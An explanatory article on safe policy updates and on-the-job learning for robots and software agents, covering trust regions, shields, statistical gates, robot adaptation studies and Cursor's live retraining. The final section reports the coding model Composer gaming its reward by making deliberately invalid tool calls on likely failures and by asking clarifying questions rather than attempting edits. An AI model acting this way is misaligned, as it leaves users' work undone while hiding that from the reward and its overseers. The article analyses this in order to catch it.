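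A log mostly records situations that the old policy led to. The more a new policy differs from the old one, the less useful the log is for predicting how the new policy will perform. One response is to limit how much each update changes the policy. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) traces this approach to conservative policy iteration, a 2002 method that mixes a small share of the new policy into the old one. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a later version from 2015, makes the best update it can find within a limited distance of the current policy.

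The usual measure of distance is KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give each action the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. With a limit of 0.01, a robot that takes A on half its trips can move to taking it on about 57% in one update. If it is wrongly learning to avoid A, it can go from 50% to 5% in about eight updates. The limit therefore gives people time to notice a mistake but doesn't prevent it.

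Theory does guarantee improvement for small enough steps, but they may have to be tiny. *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation* (2025) derives a bound of this form:

(1 − γ) × improvement ≥ estimated advantage − √2/(1 − γ) × √(KL divergence)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the left side can't exceed 1, but raising the probability of A from 50% to 60% adds a penalty of about 2. The bound therefore rarely guarantees that such a step is an improvement. TRPO uses approximations to take larger steps.

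An ordinary trust region limits change only in the situations the system currently meets. When a robot learns at night, its behavior by day may change too, because both depend on the same weights. *Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) introduces Locally Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO) to prevent this. LCPO keeps a sample of past situations and selects those whose context, such as the hour or the workload, clearly differs from the present one. It then improves the policy on new experience while limiting how much the policy's choices change in those older situations. If a step exceeds this limit or the ordinary trust-region limit, LCPO halves the step until it satisfies both.

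LCPO's anchor is what the current policy would do in the old situations, not what the system did at the time, because it may still have been learning then. LCPO needs to observe the context and have some measure of how different two contexts are, but the contexts don't need labels. It also requires that the system's actions not affect the context.

Hamadanian and colleagues tested LCPO on six tasks. One used records from a real computer cluster, where the learner decided how long to wait for slow requests. The table shows the delay for the slowest requests, so lower is better.

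| Method | Workload 1 | Workload 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LCPO, three settings | 1,048–1,076 | 586–617 |
| Best other method that learned in use | 1,701 | 604 |
| TRPO | 3,154 | 864 |
| Best policy trained in advance on all conditions | 984 | 509 |

LCPO clearly beat its rivals on the first workload and roughly matched the best of them on the second. TRPO's poor results show that limiting changes to current behavior does little to preserve older skills. LCPO also did best overall on five simulated control tasks with changing wind, but a standard replay method did better on Reacher, a robot-arm task, scoring between −12 and −8 while LCPO scored between −29 and −20. LCPO usually worked well with as few as 500 stored situations.

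The scores exclude an initial period in which the learners could explore without penalty, which a working robot doesn't get. LCPO preserves behavior whether or not it is correct. If the robot has learned during the day that A is always blocked, LCPO will preserve that belief while the robot learns at night. It also can't separate contexts that the robot doesn't observe, such as the cleaning crew's two routines.

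### Dangerous actions

Some harms are too serious to allow even once. A shield guards against them by filtering the learner's actions. Designers list the states to avoid, such as a collision, and the shield blocks any action too likely to lead to one. Most shields need an accurate model of how actions lead to those states.

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build the shield from a log instead. For each possible result of an action, they estimate a range of probabilities that narrows as the log grows. They block the action if its worst-case risk within those ranges is above the limit. With high probability, every action that remains is within the limit. The designers still have to know which states are unsafe and which results of each action are possible.

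The limit covers risk from the present moment onward, so it doesn't cap total risk. If the robot may take a 1% risk of a collision on every delivery, it could have a 63% chance of at least one collision in 100 deliveries. If every available action exceeds the limit, Galesloot and colleagues' method allows the least risky ones, and the guarantee no longer applies.

They combined the shield with SPIBB, which on its own assumes that the baseline is safe to copy. On four simulated tasks, the combination generally did better than SPIBB alone when data were scarce, and about equally well when they were plentiful. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of its runs scored higher on average than the unshielded runs did overall. On a frozen lake full of holes, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

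For smooth motion, control engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The filter changes the learner's command as little as possible so that

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k sets how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a meter from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5 meters. If k is 1 per second, it may approach at up to 2 meters per second from 2.5 meters away, but only 0.5 meters per second from 1 meter away. At half a meter it has to stop. This needs no trials if the designers know how the robot moves, but it does need accurate distance readings and brakes that can carry out the command. A person who steps toward the robot breaks the assumption that only the robot is moving.

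Neither kind of filter corrects the robot's estimates. A robot that can't hit anyone may still avoid the better corridor for years, and checking for the listed harms wouldn't reveal the mistake. A shield can even cause the hot stove effect if it blocks corridor A because of a few bad trips in the log.

### The cost of proof

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple estimate of how many trials a test needs. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the chance that their average exceeds the true rate by more than ε is at most

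e^(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5% and ε to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600 trips. That many trips gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than five points below the robot's recorded rate. Bounding the error in both directions takes about 740 trips. At 100 trips a day, the one-sided test takes six days. With a margin of one point, it would take about 15,000 trips, or five months.

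Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any success rate. For a corridor that is clear 80% of the time, the usual bell-curve approximation requires only about 170 trips for the same margin. With 150 trips down A, the robot has about an even chance of showing that A is better than B, which is known to be clear 70% of the time.

Rare harms take far longer to rule out. If the robot makes n trips without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 trips without a collision, which would take 300 days. Designers therefore have a strong reason to prevent such harms with a filter based on known physics.

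### Testing again and again

A 5% error rate applies to one planned test. Suppose a company with about 30 robots collects 600 new trips every five hours and uses each batch to test a worthless update. It runs about 34 tests a week. With a 5% chance of a false pass each time, it accepts one or two worthless updates a week, or nearly 90 a year.

Looking repeatedly at the same test also raises the chance of a false positive. The robot's record fluctuates as trips come in, and each look is another chance to catch it at a lucky moment. If a company planned a two-sided test with a 5% false positive rate, but looked five times at equal intervals and stopped as soon as the result was significant, the actual rate would be about 14%. With ten looks it would be about 19%, and if the company never stopped looking, it would eventually see a false positive.

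A confidence sequence corrects this with error bounds that hold at every number of trials at once. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid, because people can check the results whenever they like and stop for any reason. A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If check number k gets a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), the shares add up to no more than 5%, however many checks there are.

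| When the company looks | Trips needed for a margin of five points |
|---|---|
| Once, at a planned time | 600 |
| After every 100 trips | 1,800 |
| After every trip | 3,900 |

More advanced methods need fewer trips than this one, but allowing the company to check results at any time always requires more trips than a single check planned in advance. The benefit is that the company can stop early when an update is clearly good or clearly bad. Conservative bandits need bounds that stay valid under repeated checking, because the learner checks its budget before every choice. Wu and colleagues use intervals that hold simultaneously across all rounds, and Cheng's intervals also cover options that the learner generates along the way.

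A confidence sequence for one update doesn't control errors across a stream of updates. The company can divide its 5% error limit among the updates in the same way, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a worthless one to 5%. The 34th update then needs about 2,000 trips instead of 600 if the company plans to check the results only once.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the policy it replaces, ten updates could take the robot from 80% to 70% without any of them failing a test. Comparing each update with the original baseline as well as the latest version prevents this, as long as the baseline's figures are still current.

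### Whether strict gates do more harm than good

Strict tests can also block useful changes. An update that would raise the success rate by two points needs about 3,700 trips to have an even chance of passing a test against a known baseline, and the robot loses about 75 deliveries during the wait. Improvements this small may never pass if the company keeps proposing new updates.

Designers can reduce the amount of data needed by using what they know about the task. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) extended SPIBB to pool data from situations that share the same odds. For example, if the robot's wheels slip equally often on every polished floor, trips on one floor also count as evidence about the others. This reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in two of five tasks. They also removed actions that could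 not be part of the best policy whatever the odds, which reduced the data needed by a similar factor in some tasks.

Pooling also has a risk, because one wrong estimate then affects many situations. In Engelen and colleagues' worst runs, the new policy fell further below the old one with pooling than with ordinary SPIBB. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the minimum count from 200 to 1,000 reduced these losses and kept most of the benefit.

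The results from Galesloot and colleagues and from Cheng also suggest that protection doesn't have to slow learning much. Shields helped most when data were scarce, and Cheng's more precise test allowed more exploration under the same limit. All of this evidence comes from simulations with fixed odds, so it is more relevant to the complaint about wasted data than to the problem of a changing world.

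Designers can also match the strictness of a test to the harm a mistake would do. Choosing the wrong corridor loses one delivery in ten and is easy to reverse, so the robot can change corridors on fairly weak evidence. In the earlier example where the odds changed every 580 trips, the robot did well by testing each corridor 65 times. A change to how the robot moves around people should have to pass a much stricter test.

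A more serious objection is that the guarantees fail when the world changes. Old test results stop being useful, and the baseline can go out of date. If B's clear rate falls from 70% to 40%, a conservative learner that still uses the old figure will keep returning to B to rebuild a budget that no longer exists. SPIBB will keep copying the baseline wherever it lacks data, and after a change that may be almost everywhere.

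One way to keep the evidence current is to analyze the log while the system continues to learn, as Gazi and colleagues describe. This shortens the wait for the next version, but the analysis still covers only past data. LCPO is the best evidence here that a system can adapt to changing conditions without losing what it learned before. However, its results are measured performance, not a guarantee, and they depend on the system being able to observe what changed.

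The other reply is to keep testing after release and return to the baseline if results get worse. Suppose the robot has switched to A, and goes back to B if A is clear on fewer than 58 of a day's 100 trips. If A's clear rate drops to 50%, the robot has about a 93% chance of going back after the first full day. If the rate drops only to 65%, the chance is about 6% a day, so the robot would lose five deliveries a day for more than two weeks on average. Going back helps only if B is still better, and a robot that has stopped using B has no recent trips on B to check this.

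## Robots that adapt while they work

The tests in the previous section take hundreds of trials, and robots collect trials slowly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes robots that pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Each trial, including the pause after it, typically takes about four minutes. At that pace, one robot would need about 40 hours for the 580 trials needed to tell an 80% success rate from a 70% one.

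Failed attempts can also break the robot. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) warn in *RMA* that a legged robot new to rocky ground might badly damage itself before collecting even three minutes of walking data. In their physical tests, they stopped testing a method after two attempts if it was clearly failing.

Sensor readings are noisy and slightly out of date by the time the robot can act on them. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone flown in a wind tunnel, where computing and communication took at least 15 milliseconds and often 30. At 2.7 meters per second, the top speed on one of the courses, the drone travels 4 to 8 centimeters in that time.

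Practice in a simulator avoids these problems, but Behdin and colleagues note that friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely and that wear keeps changing how a robot moves. They cite a 2019 method that reduced the number of real grasps needed to train a robot from 580,000 to 5,000. At ten seconds per grasp, 5,000 grasps still take about 14 hours, compared with 67 days for 580,000.

Designers therefore try to settle as much as they can before the robot starts work. The part left to learn on the job ranges from eight numbers to hundreds of millions of network weights.

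### Adjusting a few numbers

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) adapts a walking robot by updating only eight numbers while it works. Kumar and colleagues trained a walking policy in a simulator that supplied 17 values describing the robot and the ground, such as the payload, the strength of each motor and the friction. One network compressed these values into eight numbers, which the policy took as an extra input. A real robot can't read values like friction directly, so they trained another network to estimate the eight numbers from how the joints had moved in response to commands over the last half second.

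On the real robot, this network refreshes its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest estimate to choose joint positions 100 times a second. No weights change. The design is a fast form of the tracking described earlier.

The simulated tests ran each of three trained policies through 1,000 walks. Conditions changed at random during each walk, about once every 100 steps.

| Method | Simulated walks completed |
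|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy trained to tolerate all conditions | 62.4% |
| Policy that estimates the 17 facts directly | 56.5% |
| RMA without its estimates | 52.1% |
| Policy tuned on 40,000 extra samples from the test conditions | 41.7% |

The last method did worst because conditions had changed again by the time it had adapted. RMA also worked on a physical robot, crossing oily plastic in 90% of runs and walking down outdoor stairs in 70%. But most indoor comparisons had only five trials. The robot managed a 15-centimeter step down in four of five trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to over 99%.

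A chance slip can mislead this robot for only about half a second, because the network's input covers only that period. The estimates can also be physically wrong without doing harm. For example, the robot may confuse a heavy load with a weak motor if both affect the joints in the same way, but this doesn't matter as long as the same response suits both. If the policy learned a false pattern in the simulator, however, experience after deployment won't correct it. Kumar and colleagues tested random changes in conditions, but they describe no test with a misleading cue.

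Neural-Fly updates somewhat more than RMA does. O'Connell and colleagues wrote the force of the wind on a drone as

wind force ≈ φ(motion) × a

where φ is a neural network that describes how the drone's own motion affects the force, and a is a set of coefficients for the current wind. They trained φ in advance on 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six wind speeds. In the air, only a changes. For a single coefficient, the update is

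rate of change of a = −λa + Pφ(y − φa)/R + Pφs

The first term pulls a back toward zero. In the second term, y is the measured force, so y − φa is the error in the predicted force. In the third term, s measures how far the drone is from its planned motion. P tracks the uncertainty in a and acts as an automatic step size.

Without the third term, this is a version of the Kalman filter from earlier. R represents the measurement noise, and another setting, Q, represents how fast the wind changes. If λ is zero, P settles where Q = P²φ²/R. The weight on each force error, Pφ/R, is then √(Q/R), so the drone follows the same square-root rule as the robot estimating a slowly drifting corridor. The designers set Q and R by hand, so the drone doesn't learn to tell a gust from a bad reading.

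Each update takes about three milliseconds on a computer the size of a credit card. The table shows the average distance from a figure-eight course over six laps, in centimeters.

| Wind | Standard controller | Best adaptive controller without a learned φ | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 m/s | 9.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 m/s | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 m/s | 21.6 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
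| Varying from 6.1 to 10.9 m/s | 28.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

The training flights had no wind above 6.1 meters per second, so the last three rows show results in stronger winds than φ was trained on. When O'Connell and colleagues trained φ on a different, smaller drone, the errors rose by at most about a centimeter.

They also guarded against a misleading cue. A drone tilts into the wind, so its tilt in the training data reveals the wind condition. The network could have memorized a separate force for each range of tilt, leaving nothing for the coefficients to adjust. To prevent this, they trained a second network to predict the wind condition from the output of φ, and trained φ to make that prediction fail. The coefficients for different winds then separated more cleanly. This shows that the model was better organized, but it is only indirect evidence that ignoring the cue made the drone fly better.

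O'Connell and colleagues proved that the drone's distance from its course shrinks to within a limit that depends on the errors in φ, the measurement noise and how fast the wind changes. More flying does not reduce that limit to zero. The coefficients can also fit effects that the wind did not cause. If a propeller chips, for example, the drone may correct for the lost thrust as if it were wind, which would do little harm until the real wind changed.

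### Searching a prepared map

A robot has to change its behavior more for a broken leg than for a gust of wind. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) prepared a six-legged robot for injuries without listing them in advance. They simulated millions of gaits and grouped them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. They then stored the fastest gait they found in each group, about 13,000 in all, in a map. After an injury, the robot needs to search only this map instead of every possible setting of the 36 numbers that define a gait.

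The robot chooses gaits optimistically, picking one that the map predicts to be fast or one whose speed is very uncertain. It tries the gait, estimates its speed with a depth camera, and revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the front left leg fails, the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on that leg also drop. The search ends when the best measured speed is more than 90% of the highest speed the map still predicts.

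Cully and colleagues tested their robot with a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg, and two missing legs. Across these four injuries, the search took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 meters per second, compared with 0.05 or less for a standard gait on the injured robot. The researchers ran 320 such experiments on the physical robot, including some without damage. An ordinary search over the 36 numbers, without the map, found no gait that worked.

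Luck affects this robot more than the drone because the robot may judge a gait on a single short trial. Suppose eight gaits all have a true speed of 0.20 meters per second and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the eight readings will average 0.24. If the map still predicts a top speed of 0.25, that reading ends the search, although the chosen gait is no better than the other seven. A stumble can instead make the robot avoid a whole family of good gaits. The main experiments contained ordinary measurement noise, but Cully and colleagues varied the damage and the map, not the amount of noise.

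### Retraining the robot's vision

Hansen and Wang (2021), in *Self-supervised policy adaptation during deployment*, describe a design that updates part of the policy network without any reward. One part of the network interprets camera images and another chooses actions. In training, the first part also learns a side task, inferring from two consecutive images which action the robot took between them. The robot's own actions supply the correct answers, so it can keep training on this task after deployment. It updates the image-interpreting part at every step, using only the latest observation.

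Researchers trained policies in a simulator and moved them to a physical robot arm. In one test they put a high-friction cloth on the table, and in another they used moving disco lights. When the policies were updated during deployment, the arm almost regained the success rate it had in simulation.

The method assumes that whatever improves the side task also improves the real one. A network could get better at recognizing its own movements, for instance by watching the arm's shadow, while paying less attention to the object it should pick up. The disco-light test shows that the arm can cope with a distraction, but a misleading cue would be a stronger test, because the lights had no link to success that the robot could learn by mistake.

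### Retraining the policy on the robot

Broad adaptation retrains the policy itself. In 2022, researchers at Berkeley trained a four-legged robot to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes of real practice, using a high replay ratio. DayDreamer, from the same year, trained a similar robot inside a world model. The robot walked after about an hour and then learned to withstand pushes in about ten minutes. Both studies show that learning on hardware can be fast, but the robots started untrained, so they had few skills to lose from a bad update.

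Human help can make practice more productive. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which people gave robot arms a few demonstrations and then corrected them as they practiced. The robots learned difficult skills quickly, but each policy covered only one task.

A robot that can already do its job has to decide when to start learning again and when to stop. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, March 2026) presents a framework that automates both decisions. The framework uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains the policy mostly on experience generated by that model.

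While the robot works, the world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps. The framework compares these predictions with what happens and averages the errors, separately for sensor readings and for reward. It tracks the recent mean and standard deviation of each average. If either average moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the framework flags a change.

The robot then retrains its world model and policy while it continues to act. It leaves out records from before the change. Retraining ends when several measurements have settled, including the reward, the two prediction errors, the accuracy of the world model and of the value estimates, and how much the policy is still improving. Domberg and Schildbach use several measurements because any one of them can mislead. For example, the policy may seem to have finished learning only because the world model can't yet represent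 the harder situations.

| System | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional walking figure (simulated, ten runs) | One random joint at half its gear ratio | Mostly recovered within 10,000 steps, or two minutes |
| ANYmal four-legged robot (simulated, nine runs) | One hind leg limited to a third of its speed | Steady walking after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes |
| Model car at one-tenth scale (physical) | Move from the simulator to the real track | Steady driving after about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, and simulator-level reward after about 40,000 |
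| The same car (physical) | Socks on the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps, ending with slower driving and slightly less reward |

The car was the only physical robot, and its results cover one sequence of changes, in which it crashed into the walls before it adapted. In one failed ANYmal run, the measurements never settled and the framework eventually ended the attempt, which shows that it can detect at least some failures.

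The socks exposed a weakness in the alarm. The car's reward fell by about 20% as it slipped and spun, but the average sensor error hardly changed. The error for turning speed rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors hid the increase. A mean that follows recent data may also shift gradually with slow wear, so that the alarm never goes off.

Random outcomes could also keep the alarm from going off. Suppose the delivery robot's world model predicts a reward of 0.8 for corridor A. The error is 0.2 on a clear trip and 0.8 on a blocked one, which gives a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.24 if A is clear 80% of the time. The alarm threshold, three standard deviations above the mean, is then 1.04, so no single trip could set it off, even if A had closed permanently. If the robot averages the error over 15 trips, the alarm needs eight blocked trips. That happens in 0.4% of 15-trip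 sets if A's clear rate is still 80%, and in half of them if the rate has dropped to 50%.

A false alarm would be harmful here because the robot would then set aside its old records and relearn from a handful of new trips. Domberg and Schildbach do not report how often the alarm goes off when nothing has changed, and they did not test random rewards or misleading cues. Their stopping rule doesn't protect against a false lesson either, because a robot that had wrongly given up on corridor A could still produce steady measurements.

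Reinforcement learning has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and they write that such unrestricted exploration usually makes it unsuitable for real use. They suggest adding safety rules, or a supervising controller that blocks dangerous actions, like the shields described earlier. They also argue that when a robot should stop learning depends on its job. An inspection robot with a damaged joint should perhaps learn only enough to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, while a stranded planetary rover has to keep trying.

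### Fleets that share one policy

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train the model on data from many tasks, then improve it with experience from real work, which they can pool across several robots.

Wang and colleagues did this with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves, making cocktails and brewing tea. The robots worked for four hours, giving about 60 robot-hours of experience for each method. All attempts, including failures and human corrections, went into one shared log, and the learner mixed them with older data. It received a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Every 50 training steps, it sent a new version of the policy to all the robots.

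Even here, the designers limited how much of the policy could change during the four hours. They froze the part that interprets images and language, and updated only an action module with about 300 million weights. The separate networks that estimate values kept learning in full.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
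| Imitation plus successful attempts and human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcement learning from old records | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| The same, continued on the working robots | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The grocery scores are success rates, but the scores for the long tasks are averages over five to eight steps, with half credit for a step that needed a second try. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean that the robots finished 91% of the drinks. A robot with a 91% chance of completing each of eight steps would complete all eight only 47% of the time.

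The method could favor lucky actions because it values a situation by a chosen quantile of the estimated values of recorded actions, and a high quantile gives more weight to the actions with the best records. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by lowering the quantile when the estimates vary widely. In one training run, the quantile averaged 0.52, just above the median. The researchers list the lack of an explicit model of safety as one of the method's limitations.

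*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, used up to 96 robots and a simpler learning rule. The policy imitates its own successful attempts and never its failed ones. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and finds the most similar moments in successful attempts, typically ten. The policy then practices those moments more often. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but they provide no corrections at this stage.

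The phone-packing robots started from a policy that people had trained with demonstrations and corrections, and that succeeded on 79.2% of attempts. In one working day, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, which would have taken one robot almost four weeks of nonstop work. The policy trained on the full fleet's data succeeded on 98.3% of 120 attempts by two robots that had contributed no data, an improvement far too large to be luck. Across all five tasks in the study, the average success rate rose from 81.0% to 97.3%.

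Smaller fleets did less well. With 16 robots, the success rate on phone packing reached 86.7%. A difference that large from the starting policy would occur by chance about 12% of the time with 120 attempts per policy. With eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started on both phone packing and stool assembly. The paper suggests that small fleets may not have had enough varied successes to match their failures.

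Small design choices also determined whether learning helped. With 16 robots, the researchers removed the search for similar moments, so that the policy imitated all its successes equally. Its success rate fell to 64.2%, below its starting rate of 79.2%. When they kept the search but left out one second of recording on each side of every match, success fell to 57.5%. Releasing every new policy automatically would have spread these losses to all the robots in a fleet.

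In the earlier stage with human corrections, training on a single robot sometimes made the policy worse on the three hardest tasks. The researchers suspect that the policy overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits, but they did not test this. It is the study's closest evidence of a robot learning a false pattern. Pooling data across robots would help if the false pattern differed from robot to robot, but not if the whole fleet shared it.

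Faults in a large fleet can also corrupt its records. During the 96-robot day, 22 robots had 30 faults in total. If a robot's software crashes and restarts, an action computed for the old camera image may arrive late, and the log would then pair it with the wrong situation without any sign of an error. To prevent this, the system labels each message with the process that requested it and discards any that arrive after that process has ended.

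### Learning from failures and automatic verdicts

Other systems from August to October 2026 use deployment experience in different ways. *F4R* (2026) diagnoses a working robot's failures and focuses new training on them. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) lets a robot practice largely on its own, while a commercial AI model chooses feasible tasks and judges from images whether each attempt succeeded. *CAPEX* (2026) leaves the robot's weights unchanged and stores past attempts for it to consult. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) tests each retrained policy during real work before adopting it.

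| System | Success without the learning | Success with it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F4R*, familiar conditions | 62.5% | 93.75% | 20 attempts on each of four tasks |
| *F4R*, unfamiliar conditions | 26.25% | 90% | 20 attempts on each of four tasks |
| *Find Something You Can't Do* | 55% | 71.9% | Eight tasks, five training runs |
| *CAPEX*, after at least one earlier success | 54.0% | 65.0% | 274 matched starting positions |
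| *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* | 38.3% | 50.0% | Three real-world tasks |

*F4R* also beat a method that spread the same amount of training over many kinds of variation and reached 77.5% in unfamiliar conditions. Training on the right failures therefore mattered, as it did for the phone-packing fleet.

*GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) reports that robots succeeded on every attempt at four real tasks after learning first from recorded attempts and then from their own practice with human corrections. Even twenty successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

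Robots that practice alone need a reliable way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, a typical six-hour run produced 456 attempts, which an AI model judged. At the end of training, the average success rate was 70.4% by the model's judgments and 71.9% by people's. This is reassuring, but the averages could agree even if the model misjudged many attempts, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

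Mistakes in judging whether a robot's attempt succeeded do more damage on hard tasks. Suppose a judge labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. If the robot succeeds on 80% of attempts, fewer than 3% of its recorded successes are false. If it succeeds on 30%, about 21% are false, and a robot that imitates its recorded successes would copy those failures too.

A robot's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. In *CAPEX*, a general AI model planned the movements and gave an average confidence of 94% that the robot would reach each intermediate position, but the robot reached only 70% of them. After the system adjusted these figures using recorded outcomes, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 24 percentage points to 5. The robot could then cut short plans that were likely to fail. It did so for 44% of them, compared with 0.4% when its memory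 was empty.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* describes the method closest to the update tests in the previous section. The system checks whether a candidate policy has improved the skills it was meant to improve, whether overall success has held up, and whether the policy can still do what earlier versions could. If the candidate does not pass, the robot keeps its current policy. The paper notes that these checks use real task attempts, so a bad candidate causes some failures before the system rejects it.

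### The missing tests with luck and misleading cues

Physical robots always face some randomness, so the results above show that robots can learn despite ordinary noise, but not how much more noise they could tolerate. Neither Wang and colleagues nor *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an experiment that made outcomes more random, reversed some success labels, or added a cue that predicted success in training but not later. The main results for the other foundation-model systems measure how often the robots complete their tasks, which does not answer the question either.

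Chance also plays a smaller role in these tasks than in the corridor example, where blockages depend on other people. Whether a phone ends up in its box depends mostly on what the robot does, so a success is good evidence about the actions that led to it. If the delivery robot learned by imitating its successes, it would do well with a fair log. If it began by splitting its trips evenly between the corridors, 53% of its successful trips would be down A, and repeated imitation would move it further toward A. Under the day-and-night schedule from the first section, however, 53% of its successes would be down B, and the same rule would lead it to the wrong corridor.

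The phone-packing fleet's operators could run such a test by putting a red mat under the box on most of the easy attempts and few of the hard ones, training the policy as usual, and then swapping the mats. At 24 attempts a minute, the fleet would take less than half an hour to make the 580 attempts needed to detect a ten-point drop.

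## Software agents that learn from live feedback

Software can collect trials much faster than robots can. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. It handles 580 requests, the number of trials in the corridor comparison, in about an eighth of a second. With so much data, false patterns caused by chance are a smaller problem. But most of the feedback is users' clicks, ratings and follow-up messages, which only partly show whether the software helped them.

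### Retraining a coding assistant during the day

Cursor wrote in 2025 that most other providers of language models used fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new model every few months. Cursor trained Tab on the suggestions that users accepted or rejected, and released new versions throughout the day. Behdin and colleagues put the cycle at one and a half to two hours. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers had fewer bad suggestions to dismiss.

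Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that does larger coding jobs by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company released a version, collected billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with it, turned the users' reactions into rewards and adjusted all the model's weights. It then ran a set of tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and released it if no result was significantly worse.

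The short cycle meant that nearly all the training data came from the version being trained. Older data would reflect an earlier version's habits, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on it makes it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. They also needed large batches to see any progress because the signal was so noisy. A single reaction is weak evidence of an edit's quality, since a user may complain about a good edit or keep a bad one.

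Composer's weights did not change in the middle of a conversation, so this was periodic retraining with a very short period.

Cursor also compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. With the retrained model, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. If users had kept 50% of edits before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that share to 51.1%. Detecting such a difference takes about 30,000 edits per version, according to the corridor formula. A popular coding tool can easily collect that many, but the delivery robot would need about 20 months to make as many trips. Frequent releases also raise the problem of repeated testing described earlier.

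### Two false lessons in Composer

At first, Cursor discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for discarded examples.

Composer probably learned to make broken calls because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. Suppose that on a very hard task Composer makes a valid attempt 99% of the time and a broken call 1% of the time. Most of the valid attempts fail, and each penalty makes a valid attempt slightly less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely, and no penalty reverses the increase. Similarly, a delivery robot could learn to trigger sensor faults near blocked corridors if its log left out every trip with a fault. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken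 calls as failures.

The other false lesson Composer learned was to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

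Composer learned both lessons from a badly measured reward. For the broken calls, the data omitted one kind of failure. For the questions, the reward penalized bad edits but not leaving the work undone. Chance played no real part, so with more users Composer would only have learned the same lessons faster.

The share of edits that users keep would not have revealed the second problem. Suppose users keep 90% of Composer's edits on 80 easy tasks and 40% on 20 risky ones, or 80 edits out of 100. If Composer asks questions instead of making edits on all the risky tasks, users keep 72 edits out of 80. The share rises from 80% to 90%, but less work gets finished. A company therefore has to track how often the model acts as well as how often its actions succeed.

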